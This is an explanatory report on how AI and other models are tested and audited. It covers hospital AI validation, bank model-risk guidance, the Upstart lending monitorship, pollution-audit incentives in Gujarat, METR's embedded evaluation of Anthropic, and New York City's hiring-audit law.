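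Published figures on how many hospitals test their AI models can differ a lot depending on what counts as testing. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 61% of hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had tested the models' accuracy locally. Chang and colleagues' figure for the same year is 80% if it includes hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models, and 63% if it excludes them.

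In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals that used predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of those in larger systems. Patients at independent hospitals may therefore depend on tests that someone else ran on different patients.

The survey also doesn't show how good the tests were. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, which covers interviews with 25 health-system executives, found testing methods ranging from formal test cases to limited pilots. Some executives said they struggled to test AI built into a vendor's platform, or couldn't easily try a product on their own data. This matters because 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from the company that supplied their records software.

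Two US organisations have tried to make this work more consistent. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies. Its leaders at first promoted a national network of laboratories to test medical AI. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. They advised hospitals to assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use and share reports of safety problems confidentially. They said that detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme would follow.

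Certification of this kind would give a hospital a reason to find out what it has tested. But it would examine procedures, and a hospital with a good committee and thorough paperwork could still run a poor model. Patients would be better protected if certifiers also asked to see local results for a few important models, including the number of cases each missed.

### A benefit confirmed in a randomised trial

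Researchers in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening with a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, radiologists used AI to rate each scan's risk, so that one radiologist read most low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with no increase in false alarms. To calculate those rates, the researchers also counted cancers found between screenings, which screening may have missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

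Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference in detection came from one group being healthier, or from doctors changing how they worked over time. The trial also tested the AI with the radiologists who used it, so it could have exposed a fault in how they worked together. It followed women long enough to count missed cancers, which no audit before launch could have done. The result applies to one product in one country's screening programme, and a hospital with different scanners or less experienced radiologists would still need to check its own results.

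## Evidence from finance

US banks have had official guidance on testing models since 2011, while US hospitals mostly decide for themselves how to test theirs. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It asked banks to validate each model, or check that it works as intended, using people who had neither built it nor had a stake in its approval. This is a first-party review, but government examiners can then inspect the bank's work.

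### How banks check their models

SR 11-7 divided validation into three parts, and the agencies kept them when they replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes them roughly as follows:

1. Validators review the concept. They ask whether the design, the assumptions and the choice of data suit the model's purpose. If the theory behind a machine-learning model is hard to assess, they can compare it with other models or use tools that help explain its outputs.
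2. They compare the model's outputs with what happened. If a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should default. Sixty defaults would be very unlikely if borrowers defaulted independently, although in a recession they tend to default together.
3. They keep monitoring the model as customers, products and markets change.

The agencies also want "effective challenge" from the reviewers. This requires reviewers with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the bank to fix the faults they find.

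This is a sensible system, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. Banks rarely publish their validation reports and examiners' findings are confidential, so there is no public figure for how often validators miss a serious fault.

### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew SR 11-7 and replaced it with looser guidance. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the Federal Reserve and the OCC set no such threshold in 2011, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

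The agencies now also say that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. That is reasonable, but an examiner can check reporting lines in minutes, while judging rigour may take weeks.

The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks still have to manage these systems under their general risk controls. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

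In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative AI and agents, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order.) The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could depend on how much harm a failure would do rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. The April guidance would probably not cover that agent either, because its definition of a model excludes software that merely applies rules.

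According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework creates no requirements for banks, and banks may vary how independent their reviews are depending on how the AI is used. So the framework does not oblige a bank to get an independent validation of, for example, a language model that helps decide on loans.

Vendors' models are a further problem because a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret. Under the April guidance, a bank should still learn how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, and should keep comparing the model's outputs with outcomes. A bank can make that comparison without the vendor's help, much as Michigan Medicine did with Epic's sepsis model. It is much harder for a bank to judge a design it can't see, and if the vendor's description is wrong, every bank that relies on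 that description may miss the same fault.

### The monitor of Upstart's lending model

Upstart is one such vendor. Several banks and investors make consumer loans through its platform, and they share one machine-learning model, which uses data on applicants' education as well as their finances. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using education data could penalise people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor.

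The monitor worked with two firms of statisticians and modellers and published four reports. The third, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), contains most of the test results. Few public documents show in this much detail how outsiders tested a real credit model, although the public version omits Upstart's commercial secrets.

In one test, the monitor looked for proxies, meaning inputs that help the model mainly because they stand in for race, sex or another protected characteristic. It found no good evidence of any. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that did not seem to be the main reason they were useful. The monitor tested inputs one at a time, so it could have missed a combination of inputs that acted as a proxy.

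Another test compared approval rates, using the adverse impact ratio:

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\text{approval rate of the protected group}}{\text{approval rate of the comparison group}}$$

If a lender approves 50% of White applicants and 44% of Black applicants, the ratio of the Black approval rate to the White rate is 0.88. The monitor investigated any ratio below 0.90 that chance was unlikely to explain, a stricter threshold than the 0.80 rule of thumb in US employment law. The monitor had to estimate each applicant's race.

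Of the groups the monitor tested, only Black applicants were below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and, by Upstart's own figures, in the first quarter of 2022. The 2021 data covered only people who would have been eligible for a loan from at least one partner bank, so the gap came mainly from Upstart's model, not the banks' own rules.

The gap alone didn't show that Upstart had broken the law. US lending law, as the monitor applied it, prohibits unjustified "disparate impact", in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A lender can justify such a practice by a legitimate business need, but may have to give it up if a less discriminatory practice would reasonably meet the same need. The monitor did not adjust the approval rates for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate measure of credit risk might have a fairer substitute.

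To look for one, the monitor's software retrained the model with many combinations of Upstart's inputs and different training settings, then measured each version's accuracy and approval gaps. The report focuses on two candidates.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, at 0.90 or above |
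| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Prediction of defaults | About the same | Missed more defaulters, but wrongly flagged fewer good borrowers |

The profit figures unrealistically assume that the existing model's forecasts are exactly right. Like the hypothetical online lender's deployment auditor, the monitor had no repayment records for refused applicants, so it couldn't count the profit lost when the existing model refused good borrowers.

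Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor could therefore only recommend that Upstart apply the same methods to its later models. The report appeared 21 months after the parties signed their agreement.

### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations. According to the last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the company adopted the 0.90 threshold and improved the tests it runs before every model update. Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores before the monitor began testing. But Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how accurate a fairer model must be.

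The monitor's rule is based on how much a model's measured error varies with the loans used to test it. Across five batches of loans, the average error of Upstart's model had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor would accept a fairer model if its average error was at most 10 points higher, because Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty when it launched its own model.

Upstart instead tests both models on the same batches and looks at the difference in their errors on each batch. Suppose its model's errors on five batches are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and a fairer model does 5 points worse on each. That gap is smaller than the standard error of the first model's average, which is about 7 points, so the fairer model passes the monitor's test but fails Upstart's because it did worse on every batch.

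Upstart has the better statistical argument. A batch that is hard for one model will usually be hard for the other, so the ups and downs they share don't indicate which is more accurate. The monitor's margin also shrinks as the lender does more testing. With 15 batches it would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would have barely passed. Upstart also said it typically wants a gain of at least one point before replacing a model, so a loss of 4.8 points is not obviously trivial by Upstart's own standards.

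The monitor, Relman Colfax, has a stronger argument about the consequences of requiring equal accuracy. Engineers tune a lender's existing model to do as well as possible on the lender's chosen measure, so a fairer model will often score slightly worse. A lender that insists on equal accuracy can therefore run an elaborate search before every update and never adopt a fairer model. Relman Colfax warned that such testing could become "window-dressing".

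There is also some evidence that small differences in error don't last. The monitor trained simplified versions of the existing model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the fairer version was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of five batches. This wasn't a clean test, because the monitor had used later data to choose the fairer version's inputs.

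More testing would not have ended the dispute, because statistics can't determine how much profit a lender should give up to narrow a gap in approvals. The monitor knew of no court ruling on a comparable case, and US regulators have since done less to address the question. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop reviewing banks for disparate impact. In April 2026 it also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which the monitor had cited to support replacing a variable with a less discriminatory one that predicted about as well.

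Upstart said its own proposed approach could substantially reduce the gaps in approvals, but the monitor did not validate that claim. The reports are good evidence that earlier versions of the model approved Black applicants at a noticeably lower rate, but they can't show how large the gap is today.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and reported in March 2021. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the card's launch and the first complaints, read thousands of pages of records, and interviewed people who had complained.

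The department found no unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Women and men with similar credit records generally got similar results. When the department investigated individual complaints, the bank could explain its decisions by factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Some couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to the same terms, but the bank had assessed each spouse's own record. The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

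Comparing people with similar credit records measures something different from the Upstart monitor's first test, which compared all applicants. A model could treat a man and a woman with the same record identically and still approve fewer women if women's records looked weaker for reasons largely unrelated to how reliably they repay. The New York findings are therefore fairly strong evidence against the original accusation, but they don't show that women and men had equal access to the card.

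The investigation also didn't cover other states, later versions of the model or possible racial discrimination. The department was concerned more broadly that credit scoring may perpetuate old inequalities, but its analysis of one bank's decisions couldn't establish whether it does. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million, largely because they had mishandled customers' disputes over transactions. That doesn't contradict New York's 2021 conclusion about lending, but it shows that the conclusion didn't extend to the whole product.

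### A penalty for not testing

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the attorney general of Massachusetts. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically refused certain applicants because of their immigration status.

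No court ruled on these allegations. If they are true, nobody had run even a basic check, although Upstart's use of data about applicants' colleges had drawn criticism five years earlier. An adverse impact ratio takes minutes to calculate once a lender has estimated its applicants' race. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models, keep written policies on their use and report to the attorney general. The company still does the testing, but these requirements give the state some way to check that it happens.

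### How often financial audits fall short

Auditing company accounts is a much older profession than auditing AI, with detailed standards, licensed practitioners and a regulator that re-examines their work. In 2024 inspections by the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, 39% of the audits examined had a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed an opinion on the accounts, or on the company's financial controls, without enough evidence to support it. The figure was 46% a year earlier. For the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%.

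The PCAOB mostly picks audits that it considers risky, so these figures don't mean that 39% of all audits are deficient. For example, if 10% of audits are risky, and 50% of the risky audits and 10% of the others are deficient, then 14% of all audits are deficient. Inspectors who take 80% of their sample from the risky group will report 42%. Changes in the reported rate from year to year can also reflect which audits the inspectors chose.

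A deficiency does not prove that the accounts were wrong, since an auditor who never checked a company's inventory may still have approved an accurate figure. A careful auditor can also miss a clever fraud. The PCAOB's deficiency rate measures how often inspected opinions lacked support, not the share of false accounts that auditors miss, which is largely unknown.

Even so, a fifth of the inspected audits by the largest firms lacked sufficient evidence, more than two decades after Congress created the PCAOB. Standards for AI audits are far less settled, and nobody routinely re-examines AI auditors' work, although some researchers have proposed a similar regulator for them.

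The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably didn't exist. The money was supposed to be in trustee accounts in Asia. EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade.

The standard way to verify a bank balance is to ask the bank directly. The *Financial Times* reported that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had not done this for three years with a Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's cash. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. When EY checked with two banks in the Philippines in 2020, the banks said the documents showing Wirecard's balances there were false.

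Wirecard's fees may have affected EY's judgement, but the immediate failure was that EY relied on evidence that came through the people it was supposed to be checking. More documents from the same trustee would not have helped. An auditor of AI systems who relies on logs the company selected takes a similar risk.

### Auditors' own AI tools

Accounting firms now use AI themselves, for example to pick out unusual transactions for a person to examine. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported on how the six largest firms approve and oversee such tools. The firms had procedures for certifying a tool before their auditors could use it, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Where they tracked use, they did so mainly to manage software licences.

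By the standards that US regulators describe for banks, these firms reviewed the concept behind their tools but largely skipped comparing the tools' results with actual outcomes. That comparison is harder for an audit tool than for a credit model, because a default becomes obvious within a few years, while an undetected error in the accounts may never come to light. A firm could address this by planting errors in old accounts and counting how many its auditors catch with and without the tool.

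## Who pays and controls the auditor

Wirecard chose and paid its own auditor, as most audited companies do. This lets a company influence the result without asking anyone to lie. It can pick an auditor with a reputation for leniency, and the auditor may soften criticism in the hope of winning next year's contract. A company that pays nothing can still narrow the scope, as OpenAI did when it kept its own conduct out of METR's investigation. It can also withhold access to documents or staff, or redact evidence before publication. Auditors may also be reluctant to embarrass friends or a company they hope to join.

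Some of this is simple arithmetic. Let *V* be the value to the auditor of future work with the company, and *d* the increase in the chance of losing that work if the auditor reports a fault. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes a softened report, and *L* what the auditor would then lose. Softening the report pays if:

$$dV > qL$$

Suppose an auditor expects $1 million in profit from future work, and an honest report makes losing that work 50 percentage points more likely. The honest report then costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If being caught softening the report would cost $2 million, softening it is more profitable unless the chance of being caught is at least 25%. That chance is probably low for AI auditors, since hardly anyone re-examines their work.

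### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the audit rules for some factories and compared them with others.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required yearly audits of plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to take measurements in three seasons and report them to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Even so, auditors often skipped measurements, which let them charge less than a proper audit cost. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit,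 while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
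3. Independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants still audited under the old rules, so auditors' misreporting can be compared between the two groups. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the first two, assuming auditors almost never reported a violation that didn't exist.

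| All pollutants | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Further readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that auditors missed or hid | About 65% | About 14% |
| Chance that a clean reading concealed a violation | About 34% | About 8% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles and put 73% of them just below it. The rechecks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% just below it. Auditors were apparently inventing numbers that looked compliant without attracting attention.

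In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the new rules didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. Air pollution fell by less, and that fall could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the average fall depends on a few extremely high readings under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the high readings were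 genuine.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The evidence on the accuracy bonus alone is weaker. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But the bonus started for everyone at once, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

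The parts probably also depend on one another. Random assignment stops a plant from dismissing a strict auditor, which reduces *d*. Rechecks raise *q*, and better pay raises *L* because the auditor has more to lose. A central fund alone would let plants keep choosing lenient auditors, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if rechecks were the only change.

### Factory inspections and credit ratings

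Non-randomised evidence from other industries shows a similar pattern. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so payment may not explain the whole gap.

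Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and the borrowers usually pay them for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of CDOs, which are investments built from bundles of debt. The agency's monitoring team judged these investments more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had the expertise to give better ratings than the ones it sold.

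### How far the results carry over to AI

AI auditors are probably subject to the same pressures that affect auditors of pollution, factories and bonds. But the effect found in Gujarat may not be the same size for AI audits, because a second inspector there could repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment within days. METR's reviews of Anthropic were mostly judgements about whether an argument held up, which no instrument can check. Paying auditors for accuracy would work better for narrow questions, such as whether a lender's approval rates differ between groups, because another auditor could repeat the calculation.

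Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign, and its regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. A truthful report about an AI company may have much weaker consequences.

The misconduct in Gujarat was also cruder, because auditors there made up readings. An AI evaluator is more likely to accept a narrow scope or drop an awkward sentence from its report, and rechecking its figures wouldn't reveal either.

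### Fees, free access and public money

AI evaluators get their money from different places, and each arrangement leaves the company some means of pressure.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the company can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Paid firm, such as Accenture | The audited company | Fees, repeat business and access |
| Evaluator that refuses fees, such as METR | Donors and public bodies | Access and free use of models |
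| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Access, unless the law guarantees it |

Anthropic uses a paid firm as well as METR. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation of Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

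Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year. Even if Accenture received all of it, that would be well under 1% of the firm's revenue, so Accenture could afford to lose the contract, though the loss might be much harder for the people running its evaluation business. Accenture also helps other companies adopt AI, so it has some interest in customers trusting AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm whose evaluation unit relied on Anthropic's fees would have trouble meeting that standard.

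METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies, or from donors acting at the direction of those companies' employees. It relies on foundations, individual donors, the UK institute and a contract with the EU's AI Office. It does accept large amounts of free model use. With enough donations it could pay to use public models, but access to a company's unreleased models and internal records can't be bought, so even an evaluator that refuses fees needs the company to agree to share them.

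METR's account of its early 2026 exercise with four AI companies shows what it conceded to keep their goodwill. Each company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR lists these omissions among the effects of needing good relations with the companies.

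A government institute's budget doesn't depend on the companies it tests, but it may depend on ministers who want the AI industry to grow. Unless a law requires companies to cooperate, the institute also needs their permission to see anything confidential. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Elon Musk has suggested American and Chinese labs review each other's models. A rival lab would have little reason to be lenient, but an obvious reason to exaggerate faults and learn trade secrets.

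### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower progress in AI capabilities. As the first step, he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The passage, which Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, reproduces, gives the evaluators three jobs:

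- They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
- They would report incidents.
- They would help assess the alignment of the training process as well as of finished models.

Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever other companies did. He compared it with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. His main argument was that although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

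By mid-October, six METR researchers had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It gave up any veto over publication and limited redactions to categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

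Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". He expects evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays to befriend the people they should be criticising. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also objected to the redactions. Chiodo thought the first proposal already gave up too much by reserving the right to redact, and Edwards expected politics and commerce to drive decisions about redactions.

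Chiodo doesn't want auditors kept at a distance, though. He argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. The disagreement is therefore about whether auditors can get that access without becoming part of the company. Auditors who interview staff regularly would form fewer friendships than those who work in the company's office every day, but they would hear only what staff choose to tell them and wouldn't see decisions being made.

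METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports closer access, because extra time at OpenAI allowed the team to correct its first impressions. So does METR's November examination of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, which nobody could have worked out from the public version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

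The same assessment also supports Edwards's worry. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore got a better-informed conclusion but had to trust METR for much of it, which makes METR's own independence more important.

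Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check, arguing that it has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. This is a good objection to the comparison with banking, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. Amodei (2026) seems to accept part of the point, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists embedded evaluators among the things that AI legislation should cover. But even with a legal requirement, companies would keep much of their influence if they could still choose the evaluators.

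### The dispute over effective altruism

Some of METR's critics are more concerned about its staff's connections and beliefs. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to the companies they would examine and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists consider advanced AI a grave danger. Some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies.

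The critics point to personal ties between auditors and AI companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it had to follow accountants' rules on conflicts of interest.

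METR replies that it takes no money from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

These criticisms imply opposite errors. An evaluator who is convinced that AI is dangerous might raise false alarms, while one with friends at a company might miss or play down its faults. METR's published work gives some evidence against the second charge. In May, a METR review (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. The November assessment also led to an awkward headline for Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the company's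 pace with Amodei's appeals to slow down.

The November finding is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because it also supported Amodei's argument that AI development was accelerating dangerously. Published criticisms also can't show what an evaluator left out. The board appointment came too late to have been a formal conflict of interest during the investigation, but its timing doesn't show how close evaluators may be to the people they evaluate.

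The small size of the field justifies using people with some connections, but not letting them judge their friends' work. A company could add reviewers from outside the field, such as accountants or aviation safety engineers, although they would need time to learn the technology. Large commercial firms have fewer ties to effective altruism, but they may hope to sell other services to the company they are auditing.

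### Which reforms would help

Under pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. A company could then no longer punish criticism by withholding fees, but it could still restrict an auditor's access. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would accept a levy. The fund's managers would also have to be independent of the companies that contribute to it, or several companies could punish a strict auditor together.

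Random assignment has better evidence, though only as part of a package of reforms. An auditor gains little from a reputation for leniency if companies can't choose their auditors. Frontier AI has only a handful of capable evaluators, compared with Gujarat's 42 audit firms in the first year, so a company could often guess which one it would get, but it still couldn't dismiss an auditor for being strict. A company should be able to object to an auditor over a documented conflict of interest or security problem, but someone else would have to rule on the objection.

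Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. Disclosure takes little effort, and Gyges could have criticised much less without it. But readers who know that an evaluator has friends at a company still can't tell which sentences in its reports those friendships affected. Voluntary disclosure can also make a candid evaluator look worse than a secretive one, so every auditor should have to answer the same questions about fees, free credits, shareholdings and close personal ties.

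Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. In a small field, a complete ban could exclude some of the best-qualified people. A narrower rule would stop people from auditing a recent employer or joining a company they had just audited. The former Anthropic employee at METR could then work on an audit of Google but not of Anthropic. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so this rule would restrict their careers, though more demand for audits would benefit their employers.

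Support for rotating auditors is mixed. During the debate over the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the requirement. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years with each plant, but false reports were still common, perhaps because each new auditor also needed the plant's business. The factory study suggests that rotating individual auditors might help. METR or Accenture could replace a few members of an embedded team at a time, so that newcomers could learn the systems before everyone who understood them had left.

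None of these reforms would reveal whether an auditor had missed something, which the rechecks in Gujarat were meant to do. For an AI audit, an outside body could wait until the auditor had submitted its results, then pick a fifth of the tests at random and have another team repeat them with the same access. Based on the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit, this might add roughly $60,000 to $120,000. The second team should also be able to ask about anything the first team left out, because repeating the same tests can't reveal whether the audit's scope was too narrow.

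## Legal audit requirements and auditor qualifications

A law can make a company get an audit it would otherwise avoid. To do much good, the law also has to specify which companies need an audit, what the auditor must test and who may do the work. Since 2023, New York City has required independent audits of some hiring software and the EU has required them of the largest online platforms, so researchers have had results to study.

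### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

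The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. These work like the adverse impact ratio in the Upstart reports, except that the auditor always divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The law doesn't require tests for bias by age or disability.

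It also sets no pass mark. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.6 if it publishes the figure, although using the tool may break other discrimination laws. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice needs further investigation.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, it interviews 8% of the men and 2% of the women, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

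### What a missing audit means

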